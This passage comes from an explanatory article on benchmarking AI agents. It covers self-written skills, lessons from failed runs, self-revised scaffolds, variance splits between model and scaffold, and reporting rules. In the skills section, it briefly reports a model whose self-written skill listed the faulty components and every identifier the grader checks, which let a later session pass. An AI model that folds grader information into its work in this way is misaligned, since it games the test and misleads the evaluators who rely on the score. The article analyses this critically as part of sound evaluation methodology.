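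*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no significant improvement in performance from repository instruction files, although agents followed the instructions and explored and tested the code more thoroughly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) deletes the file from the project in every condition and supplies the text only through the channel under test. This is a useful precaution because an agent in the bare condition could otherwise open the file.

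### Skills that models write before a task

In the self-written condition in SkillsBench, one session of the model read the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill. Compared with having no skill, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.1 points lower, GPT-5.5 11.3 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.5 points lower.

This is weaker evidence against self-written advice than it looks. Li and colleagues audited some of the GPT and Gemini runs, and in 10 of 12 the second session never opened or mentioned the skill. An unopened document can hardly cost 11 points, so part of the loss probably comes from something else in the set-up. Other runs did suffer from bad advice. One skill insisted that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, and the resulting mass was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The maintainers later changed that task's grader to accept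 the millimetre reading as well.)

The best result had a different problem. The model wrote a skill for repairing a web page while it had access to the test environment, and the skill listed the faulty components and every identifier that the grader checks. The second session passed. Because the model did all the work itself, the pass may be fair evidence that it can repair this page given two sessions, but it isn't evidence that the model can write useful advice for other pages.

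Bek and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of runs. The average score rose by only 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the average number of tokens rose by nearly two thirds. The skills probably added little because a model that has not yet attempted a task can write down only what it already knows, which it could have used anyway.

Tao and colleagues had an agent try out draft skills, read the records of the runs and revise the drafts. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the revised skills and 56.4% with the human-written ones. Because the revised skills draw on earlier attempts, how well the 60.7% predicts performance on new tasks depends on which tasks supplied the feedback.

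### Lessons from failed attempts

Lessons recorded from a task can greatly improve an agent's success on that same task. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which studies agents that analyse satellite images, a hint based on failed runs raised success from 23.5% to 69.3%. On two tasks where the agent had never succeeded, success rose to 57% and 52%. Giving away part of the solution did no harm there, because the aim was to collect successful runs as training material. As a benchmark score, however, 69.3% would badly overstate how well the agent does on unfamiliar tasks.

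Even when a score is known to include earlier attempts, the recorded lessons may not have raised it. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent answered 36% of a set of difficult questions on its first attempt and 49% within five attempts when it could read its own reflections on each failure. The same agent reached 50% within five attempts without any reflections, simply because it had more chances.

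In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues compared this kind of plain retry with three published methods of recording lessons. Reflexion keeps the model's account of each failure, Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single sheet of advice, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. (Bai and colleagues adapted the last two to learn only from failures at the current task.) All the methods shared the same first attempt and could make up to six. The table shows the share of 100 online shopping tasks that each solved:

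| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without lessons | 45% | 39% | 50% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 46% | 45% | 39% |
| ACE | 59% | 50% | 45% |

The lessons helped the first two models and seem to have hurt the third, GLM, although only its drop with Dynamic Cheatsheet is clearly larger than chance. A wrong diagnosis can commit every later attempt to the same bad approach, while a fresh start may find a better one. In a separate test on household tasks, the model solved 15 tasks after reading reflections that it missed with plain retry, and missed 13 that it solved with plain retry. Bai and colleagues also tested their own method, in which the model divides its remaining attempts between following a lesson and trying something else. It beat plain retry for all three models on both of their main benchmarks, though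 the gains for GLM could be due to chance.

### Scaffolds that models revise themselves

Besides writing notes, a model can rewrite the scaffold itself. Developers usually report the gain on the same tasks that guided the rewriting. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three models and a limit of five attempts per task.

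When the graders' tests were available as feedback, five rounds of rewriting the scaffold solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% for five independent attempts in the original scaffold. Without that feedback, the final rewritten scaffold scored 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the original, while making five attempts and letting the model choose the best scored 72.3%. Wang and colleagues then rewrote the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewrite.

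Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran a similar test on ARC-AGI-3. A model built a complete scaffold for the puzzle games, tried it on five of them and revised it twice. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated this 27 times across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, froze every version, and tested it on 20 games not used in the revisions. The average score rose by 8.4 points on the five development games and by 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the other 20.

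The models never chose to keep an earlier version, even when a revision was worse. Deploying whichever version had scored best on the development games would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.7). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on the same benchmark when the model revised its scaffold while playing a single game. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 on the 25 public games when it could revise its scaffold and 43.3 when it could refine only its play. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote tools for comparing screens and tracking routes, and used each one in the game it was written for. The two studies are compatible, since a tool that fits one game may not help with the next. Revising a scaffold during a game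 is more like taking notes during a task, and it counts as the model's own capability if the budget is the same in both conditions.

### Testing lessons on tasks their author has not seen

These results suggest a procedure for any stored advice that is supposed to be useful beyond the tasks it came from:

1. Divide the tasks into a writing set and a test set. For the timesheet benchmark, all the faults from one program should go into the same set, or the lessons may describe a program that appears in the test.
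2. Let the model write and revise its lessons on the writing set, and record what this costs.
3. Freeze the lessons, along with any scripts and changes to the scaffold.
4. Run the test set with the lessons and without them, and save everything the model receives in both conditions.
5. Spend the same total budget on extra attempts without the lessons.

The last step needs some arithmetic, because the cost of writing is spread over every task that uses the lessons. Let $W$ be the cost of writing them, $N$ the number of test tasks, $c_L$ the cost of an attempt with the lessons, and $c_0$ the cost of one without. The fair number of attempts per task without lessons is

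$$k = \frac{W + N c_L}{N c_0}.$$

Suppose that writing the timesheet lessons cost as much as 300 attempts, that there are 100 test tasks, and that attempts cost the same with or without lessons. Then $k = 4$. The model should make four attempts at each task and choose which repair to submit without seeing the grader's verdict, since it wouldn't have that in real use. Invented results might look like this:

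| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Writing set, no lessons | 40% |
| Writing set, with lessons | 80% |
| Test set, no lessons, one attempt | 40% |
| Test set, with lessons, one attempt | 55% |
| Test set, no lessons, best of four by the model's own choice | 52% |

The lessons add 40 points on the tasks they came from but only 15 on new ones, so much of their content is specific to the writing set. Their advantage over an equal amount of extra computation is just 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. If the office has 1,000 programs to repair, however, $k$ falls to 1.3, and the lessons look much more worthwhile.

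Freezing the lessons prevents the model from learning during the test, but evaluators sometimes want to measure such learning. They can let the model update its lessons after each task, provided that every task is scored only once and the lessons contain no information from the grader that a real user wouldn't supply. Repeating the test with the tasks in several random orders then shows whether the model improves as it goes or the later tasks were just easier.

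## Estimating model and scaffold effects from many runs

Researchers have used leaderboards and large comparison studies, which cover many models in many scaffolds, to estimate how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Their estimates conflict, mostly because the split depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks they compared. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 16 agents on four benchmarks and found that the choice of model accounts for 86% of the variance in scores on one and 9% on another.

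### Running every model in every scaffold

In a factorial design, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The average score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ then splits into four parts:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's own average lies above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever remains: the amount by which this pairing does better or worse than the two averages predict. In a complete grid, the variances add up:

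$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma).$$

The smallest such grid has two models and two scaffolds. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides one for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold, SWE-Agent, has its own commands for editing code. The other, the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on several benchmarks.

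| | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 points |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% | 12% | 34 points |
| Difference between models | 22 points | 22 points | Interaction: 0 |

The overall average is 40%. The two models' averages are 11 points above and below it, and the two scaffolds' averages are 17 points above and below it, so the variance is $11^2 + 17^2 = 410$. The scaffold accounts for 70% of that variance and the model for 30%. Both models gain 34 points from SWE-Agent, so there is no interaction between model and scaffold.

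The interaction is zero only when measured in percentage points. Statisticians often convert a pass rate $p$ to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, SWE-Agent adds 1.42 for Claude (from −0.66 to 0.75) and 1.83 for GPT-5 (from −1.99 to −0.16), so the interaction is about 0.42 in GPT-5's favour. SWE-Agent multiplies Claude's odds of success by 4.1 and GPT-5's by 6.2. If it had multiplied GPT-5's odds by only 4.1, GPT-5 would have scored 36% instead of 46%. Percentage points suit a buyer who wants to know how many more programs an agent will repair, while logits suit claims about underlying ability. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, because whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale.

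Neither result is precise, because each score comes from a single run of 50 tasks. If the four scores were independent, the 95% interval for the interaction would be about ±25 points. Using the same tasks in all four cells probably narrows this, but the estimate of exactly zero is still partly luck, and chance could easily produce the interaction in logits too. With one run per pairing, $\gamma$ also includes random variation between runs, so evaluators need repeated runs to separate that variation from a real interaction.

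The shares also depend on which models are in the grid. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 24% in SWE-Agent and 2% in the generalist scaffold. If it replaces GPT-5 in the table, the model accounts for 64% of the variance and the scaffold for 35%. The scaffolds are the same, but the two models are further apart.

All three models date from 2025, and the benchmark has since become too easy to show such differences. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the top three models at 96% to 97% as of September 2026, all in the same simple scaffold, so there is almost no variance among the best models to split into model and scaffold effects.

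### Separate abilities for models and scaffolds

Most leaderboards lack results for many combinations of model and scaffold, because developers submit their newest model in their newest scaffold. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models almost never run in older scaffolds, so the data can't show whether the model or the scaffold produced an improvement. No statistical method can separate the two effects if there is no overlap at all. *CurveShift* avoids the problem by using LiveCodeBench, where models write solutions to programming problems without an agentic scaffold.

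Where there is some overlap, item response theory can help. Exam designers developed it to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its simplest form, candidate $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

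A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher answers it correctly 73% of the time. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so a candidate who gets 60% on a hard set of questions receives a higher ability estimate than one who gets 60% on an easy set.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split the ability of an agent into one part for the model and one for the scaffold:

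$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - b_j).$$

For example, a model with ability 1 in a scaffold with ability −0.5 has a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0.5. In a scaffold with ability 0.5, its chance rises to 73%. Ge and colleagues could combine data from four coding benchmarks because individual models and scaffolds recur across leaderboards, even though exact combinations rarely do.

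The additive formula predicts well. Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then used the formula to predict which tasks those agents would pass. For a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the formula gave the success the higher probability about 93% of the time, compared with about 85% when using only each task's average pass rate. Letting each model respond more or less strongly to good scaffolds did not improve the predictions. However, a formula can do well on this measure mainly by separating strong agents from weak ones and easy tasks from hard ones, so the test could miss moderate interactions between model and scaffold.

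Another check used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers ran all the models in one scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities from those runs alone, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with those from their full analysis. This is weaker evidence that the method isolates the model than it appears, because the two sets of estimates share much of their data. The average model had run in only about three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, having so few scaffolds per model also limits how well the data can test the formula.

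The estimates of scaffold ability are much less certain. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 occur only once, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a good result came from the scaffold or from the one model it was paired with. Ge and colleagues found that scaffolds that occurred once, with a strong model, tended to get high ratings.

An additive model also gives each scaffold one rating that applies to every model and task. Claude Code's rating, −0.71, is among the lowest because it appeared only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds. That rating would be a poor guide to CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on that benchmark in Claude Code and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for it. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive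 formula may stop working as developers train more models alongside their own scaffolds.

### Why the comparison studies disagree

Published estimates of the scaffold's effect range from almost zero to larger than the model's. Vats and Golev compared three open-source coding scaffolds in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and reported one of the smallest effects. Zhang and colleagues report one of the largest in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

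| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue | 64 pairs of public results on nine benchmarks, with the same model in two scaffolds | Median gap of 15.6 points, largest 48 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Regression on Holistic Agent Leaderboard data, adjusted for benchmark and price | Scaffolds explain more variance than models |
| Starace | Five models in three scaffolds, 139 general-assistant questions, three attempts each | Gaps of up to 28 points for one model |
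| Vats and Golev | Two models in three scaffolds, 50 command-line tasks | Gaps of 0 to 8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Stop Comparing* | Three models in three scaffolds, 100 coding tasks, two runs | Gaps of 8.5 to 13 points for one model |
| *When Agents Fail* | Four models in four scaffolds, four benchmarks, four runs | Scaffolds account for 3% to 67% of the variance |

A scaffold effect is always a difference from some other scaffold, so its size depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialised scaffolds with the leaderboard's generalist one, and note that many scaffolds would look extremely effective against a baseline without tools. The generalist scaffold was a weak baseline for coding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that SWE-Agent outperformed it in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Vats and Golev compared three scaffolds meant for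 the same kind of work, so the smaller gaps they found are unsurprising.

For the data from the main SWE-bench leaderboards, Donahue paired each model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one, so the gaps show how far apart scaffolds can be rather than how much a typical change matters. Donahue also took the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences add to the median instead of cancelling out. For example, if two scaffolds each had a true pass rate of 50% and their results were independent, the median gap between them on 50 tasks would be about 7 points.

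Gundlach and colleagues first predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, using a regression. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the predictions more than adding the model's. But stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost variable already accounted for part of their advantage. Most scaffolds in the data also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Changes in model rankings between scaffolds are easier to interpret. On GAIA, the set of general-assistant questions that Starace also used, two models kept the same order in both scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

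Starace's largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions, where it scored 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles and 56% in ReAct. These figures exclude trials that hit a fault between the testing software and Anthropic's service. If those trials count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds other than ReAct. The interaction between model and scaffold was statistically significant either way, so Starace's conclusion that scaffolds help some models more than others doesn't depend on this choice. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions Opus gained at least as much from a good scaffold as the smaller Claude models did.

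**Tasks.** The clearest evidence on this comes from *When Agents Fail*, because the models and scaffolds are the same throughout. Its average scores give this split for the four benchmarks on which all 16 agents ran:

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (service requests over several turns) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
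| SWE-bench-45 (code repair) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning with long histories) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

On LOCA-Bench, all four models did best in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. MiniMax M3 scored 87% there and 13% in another scaffold, Pi CLI. The scaffold may have mattered so much because a long history gives it more opportunities to lose or preserve information. On SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI gave MiniMax one of its worst scores, 31% compared with 63% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better in Codex CLI than in OpenCode. DeepSeek beat MiniMax in Codex CLI but was far behind it in OpenCode, so an evaluator who tested in only one of these scaffolds would have ranked the two models differently depending on which one they chose.

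Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different amounts of computation. Vats and Golev found that tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40 between scaffolds. A tight token limit might have made the gaps in pass rate much larger. *When Agents Fail* matched resource limits across agents, but public leaderboards often don't.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing* that for long tasks and frontier models of comparable capability, the scaffold often determines performance more than the model does. They say the claim would be false if a factorial experiment under those conditions found more variance between models than between scaffolds.

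Their own experiment fits the claim. GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 repaired code in a minimal scaffold, an improved one, and a full one with self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. In the three-way split of the variance, scaffolds accounted for 88%, models for 3%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 9%.

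That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. The team chose three models for their nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and built three scaffolds to differ as much as possible in features it expected to matter. Comparing similar models in very different scaffolds was bound to increase the scaffold's effect relative to the model's, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is typical. They also report six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 trials.

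The public data they cite are also mixed. They say that gaps between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini are much larger than gaps between models, which is true of the three models they name. But across the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard table, scores in SWE-Agent alone range from 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning down to 24% or less, a spread at least as large as the biggest gap between scaffolds.

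*When Agents Fail* comes close to the proposed test. With all four models included, the model accounts for more variance than the scaffold on two of the four benchmarks. Without Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is the weakest model on all four benchmarks and may not be comparable to the others, models still account for 43% of the variance on VitaBench and scaffolds for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2 the shares are 37% and 25%, which are too close to establish which has the larger effect.

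The estimates from Ge and colleagues also suggest that models matter more than scaffolds. The models ranked 15th and 60th of 74 have estimated abilities of 1.62 and −1.30, compared with 0.51 and −0.46 for the scaffolds ranked 15th and 58th of 72. But the models range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so much of their spread reflects several years of progress, whereas the thesis concerns models of similar strength.

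Scaffolds affect scores enough, and unpredictably enough, that a lead of a few points between models in different scaffolds is very weak evidence of which model is better. That is reason enough to disclose the scaffold, although scaffolds don't always matter more than models, even among models of similar strength.

### Deciding whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure

Averages don't explain why an agent failed a particular task. The evaluator can get some way by running the same task again with one part changed, several times for each combination:

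| | Other models succeed in this scaffold | Other models fail in this scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **This model succeeds in other scaffolds** | The two work badly together | The scaffold is probably at fault |
| **This model fails in other scaffolds** | The model is probably at fault | The task may be too hard, or the grader faulty |

It also helps to separate runs that broke off or delivered nothing usable from runs that ended normally with the wrong result. *When Agents Fail* calls a run a valid completion if the agent stops normally and leaves something the grader can assess, right or wrong. On AgentSkillOS, which tests whether agents choose suitable skills and deliver finished files, MiniMax M3 averaged 36 out of 100 in Codex CLI. About a third of its runs were valid completions, and those averaged about 95. Most of the lost score therefore came from the other runs, though the valid completions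 may have been on easier tasks.

However, a high rate of valid completion doesn't rule out a scaffold problem. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 completed nearly every attempt in Codex CLI and Pi CLI but scored only 12 out of 100 in each, compared with 70 in OpenCode. In 40% of the Pi CLI attempts, the model's response left out an action planned in its reasoning. Those attempts scored barely lower than the others, so something else must have caused most of the gap.

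Log searches have similar limits. In three benchmarks that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* examined, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The obstacle may not have caused the failure, since an agent can recover from it and still get the answer wrong for another reason. Fixing the obstacle and rerunning the task would show whether it mattered.

### Why a scaffold effect is not the effect of advice

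None of these studies measures how much supplied strategy adds to a score, because they change the whole scaffold, not just the strategy. SWE-Agent and the generalist scaffold have different editing tools as well as different prompts. The SWE-Agent runs also cost about four times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($506 against $128 for all 50 tasks) and nearly three times as much for GPT-5 ($163 against $58), before any discount for reusing stored text. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the 34-point gap.

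In Starace's experiment, ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two scaffolds had, and it had no text editor. The other two had identical tools but organised the work differently. With Opus, their advantages over ReAct were almost the same, at 1.20 and 1.29 logits, so the tools, rather than planning, may explain much of the gap. Organisation clearly mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, though. On the easier questions, it scored only 23% in the scaffold that writes a full plan before acting, well below its score in the three-role scaffold, which had the same tools.

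Matching resources removes only some of these differences. The agents in *When Agents Fail* had the same tool permissions and limits, but each scaffold kept its own prompts, history management and error-recovery rules. OpenCode's advantage on SWE-bench-45 might therefore come from good advice, a convenient interface or something else.

The evaluator can isolate the effect of advice by adding it to the grid as a third factor. With four models, two scaffolds and a prompt with or without the timesheet checklist, there are 16 combinations. For each of the eight pairings of model and scaffold, the checklist's effect is the score with it minus the score without it. The average of these effects estimates how much the checklist adds in general. Comparing them across models shows whether it helps some more than others, as the manager's notes did in the lamp simulation, and comparing them across scaffolds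 shows whether the interface affects how well models use it. The evaluator has to use the same checklist everywhere and first remove any similar advice from the scaffolds' own prompts, because otherwise a small effect may only mean that a scaffold already contained the advice. This design can't isolate the effect of strategy written as code, like ComtradeBench's automatic retries, unless someone builds a version of the scaffold that leaves those decisions to the model.

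### Effects in standard deviations

Researchers on coaching often express gains in standard deviations, so that they can compare tests with different scales. The usual formula divides the gain by the spread of scores among test-takers:

$$d = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{y}_{\text{without}}}{s}.$$

For the SAT, $s$ describes a large population of students, but for a benchmark it describes whichever models the evaluator happened to test. The choice of models can therefore greatly change the effect measured in standard deviations. In the three-by-three experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the full scaffold scored 10 points above the minimal one on average. The standard deviation among models in the same scaffold was only about 1.5 points, so the effect is roughly 6.5 standard deviations. Among the four models in *When Agents Fail*, the standard deviation on SWE-bench-45 is about 11 points,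 so a 10-point gain would be 0.9 standard deviations.

When results are pass or fail, statisticians can instead convert a difference in logits:

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\Delta L \approx 0.55\,\Delta L.$$

By this formula, moving from the generalist scaffold to SWE-Agent raises performance by 0.78 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.01 for GPT-5. The formula assumes that a continuous level of performance underlies each pass or fail, and these are standard deviations of that level. The result doesn't depend on which other models the evaluator tested, but it doesn't show how far the gain would move a model up a ranking.

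The scaffold effect of 0.78 and the roughly 0.15 that commercial coaching adds to each section of the SAT are measured on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show that a scaffold is worth five times as much as a course. The coaching figure is based on variation between students, and the scaffold figure on a hypothetical variation behind single results. The comparisons also differ, because coached and uncoached students take the same exam with the same materials and time limit, while SWE-Agent uses different tools and costs more.

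The closest counterpart to a coaching effect is the gain from a hint alone, with the same model, tools and budget in both conditions. An evaluator who converts this gain to standard deviations should still report it in points, give the formula and, if the formula uses the spread between models, name those models.

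## Reporting a score and judging a published one

An evaluator who tests models with and without advice gets several scores for each model, but most leaderboards show only one. Readers can't work out the missing scores later, so the evaluator has to plan the report along with the test.

### Eight design rules

1. Write down the claim, including what does not count as the ability, before running any trials. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever claim the results fit. This takes an afternoon, or longer if colleagues disagree about what the benchmark is for.
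2. Save everything the scaffold sends to the model in a few pilot trials, read the scaffold's code, and have two people classify what it supplies. Advice can hide in tool descriptions and error messages. A large scaffold may take several days.
3. Give every model the same access support, and remove advice on the decisions named in the claim. A model that fails because of a clumsy tool, or passes because of somebody else's plan, shows little about its own ability. The scores may be lower than those the providers advertise, which can be awkward to explain.
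4. Write and revise prompts on tasks that don't count towards the score. Advice fitted to the test tasks can give away parts of their solutions. This leaves fewer tasks for the test itself.
5. Run each model with the bare prompt, with neutral text and with the advice. Only this comparison shows what the advice adds. It triples the number of trials.
6. Report each condition separately, with its margin of error and the number of runs that crashed or timed out. A single percentage hides all of this. The result is harder to quote in a headline.
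7. Publish the prompts and logs, or deposit them with somebody independent. Outsiders can't otherwise check what the model was told. Somebody has to remove private data first, and published text may leak into training data.
8. Number the versions of the scaffold, and rerun at least one older model whenever it changes. Otherwise a better scaffold can look like a better model. Each change costs an extra run, which becomes impossible once a provider withdraws the older model.

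Rule 4 can make a score much less precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government AI institutes, lists tuning prompts on the data behind the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that would leave 40 to 60 for the score, with a standard error of 6 to 8 percentage points. It adds that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. Someone writing only one checklist can probably manage with 20 tuning tasks.

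### What existing proposals require

Several papers propose what a benchmark report should disclose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) proposes a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold in seven layers, from runtime limits to permissions. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) calls for leaderboards to require a short set of metadata with every submission. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task and grader design as well as reporting. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) introduces a form for auditing published papers.

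| Proposal | Requirements that bear on supplied strategy | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Harness Card (Zhang and colleagues) | Tool list, memory, retries, self-checks, rollback | The wording of prompts and tool descriptions; who wrote them |
| Submission metadata (Gorinova and colleagues) | Scaffold version; one ablation of something other than the model | The prompt itself; the ablation need not involve advice |
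| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues) | Open scaffold code; a clear statement of the capability being tested | Any check for advice |
| Audit form (Moghadasi and Ghaderi) | The system prompt, in full or as a hash; tools; stopping rule | Skill documents and recorded lessons; the score without them |

The Harness Card covers strategy written as code much better than strategy written as text. An evaluator could add a hint about where faults usually occur without changing any entry on the card. In the table specifying their own scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues list a "lightweight per-step self-check" but do not give the wording of the instruction for it.

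Gorinova and colleagues ask for the scaffold version, but this identifies the prompt only if outsiders can look that version up and the scaffold doesn't fetch more text while it runs. Their ablation requirement is useful, but a team could satisfy it by changing the container size without changing the scaffold's advice.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem in principle. They define a valid task as one an agent can solve if and only if it has the capability being tested. This definition rules out a planning test with the plan in the prompt. But their specific checks for task validity cover other faults, such as data left over from earlier runs, access to the answers or a wrong reference solution. A benchmark could pass all of them with the timesheet checklist in its prompt.

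A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Publishing one lets outsiders confirm that two runs used the same prompt without seeing it, but they still can't tell whether the prompt contains advice. Four more lines on any of these forms would cover most of what is missing:

- the full text of the advice, or its hash and the name of whoever holds the text
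- who wrote it, whether a person or a model
- which tasks, and which models' failures, the writer had seen
- each model's score without it.

Current reporting doesn't meet even the existing proposals. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, none of the eight papers on agentic benchmarks fully disclosed its scaffold, and none reported what the trials cost. However, only one person scored the papers, and full marks for the scaffold required an exact identifier for the software environment as well as the prompt, so the low marks don't show that the eight teams were hiding advice they gave the model.

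### One benchmark from claim to report

A hypothetical new benchmark has 200 repair tasks, each in a different program. The evaluator wants to know which of two models more often finds a workable order of steps when both have a shell, a limit of 50 steps and no advice on method.

During the audit, the evaluator finds the five-step checklist in the system prompt. The editing tool's description also contains an instruction to reproduce the error first. The evaluator deletes that instruction, keeps the explanation of how the tool handles spaces, and tests the checklist as a separate condition. After trying out the prompts on twenty tasks outside the test set, the evaluator runs each model once on every test task in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,200 trials.

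| | Bare prompt | Neutral text | Checklist | Checklist minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Model B | 52% | 53% | 55% | 2 points |
| A minus B | −12 points | −11 points | 3 points | 14 points |

The strategy effect is the score with the checklist minus the score with neutral text:

$$58 - 42 = 16 \text{ points for A}, \qquad 55 - 53 = 2 \text{ points for B}.$$

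B leads by 12 points with the bare prompt, and A leads by 3 with the checklist. A leaderboard that used only the checklist would therefore list the models in the opposite order from one that used only the bare prompt. But A's lead is too small to mean much. The standard error of A's score with the checklist is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points, and B's is about the same. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, and its 95% interval runs from −7 to 13. It would take roughly 2,100 tasks for the interval around a 3-point gap to exclude zero. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows the interval, but here they would have to disagree on fewer than about ten of the 200 tasks for the gap to be convincing.

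The evaluator could publish this:

> Model B passed 52% of 200 Python repair tasks and model A passed 40%, a gap of 12 points (95% interval 2 to 22). Both models had a shell, 50 steps and no advice on method. A five-step checklist raised A's pass rate by 16 points (6 to 26) and B's by 2 (−8 to 12), compared with neutral text of the same length. The checklist's writers had seen 20 other tasks but none of these 200. It is unclear from this test which model is better with the checklist.

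The results do not support these sentences:

| Sentence | Why not |
|---|---|
| "A is better than B when both have a checklist." | The 3-point gap could easily be chance. |
| "The checklist doesn't help B." | An effect of up to 12 points is compatible with the data. |
| "Checklists help weak models more than strong ones." | The test covered two models and one checklist. |
| "B plans better than A." | B repaired more programs, which also takes skill at carrying out a plan. |

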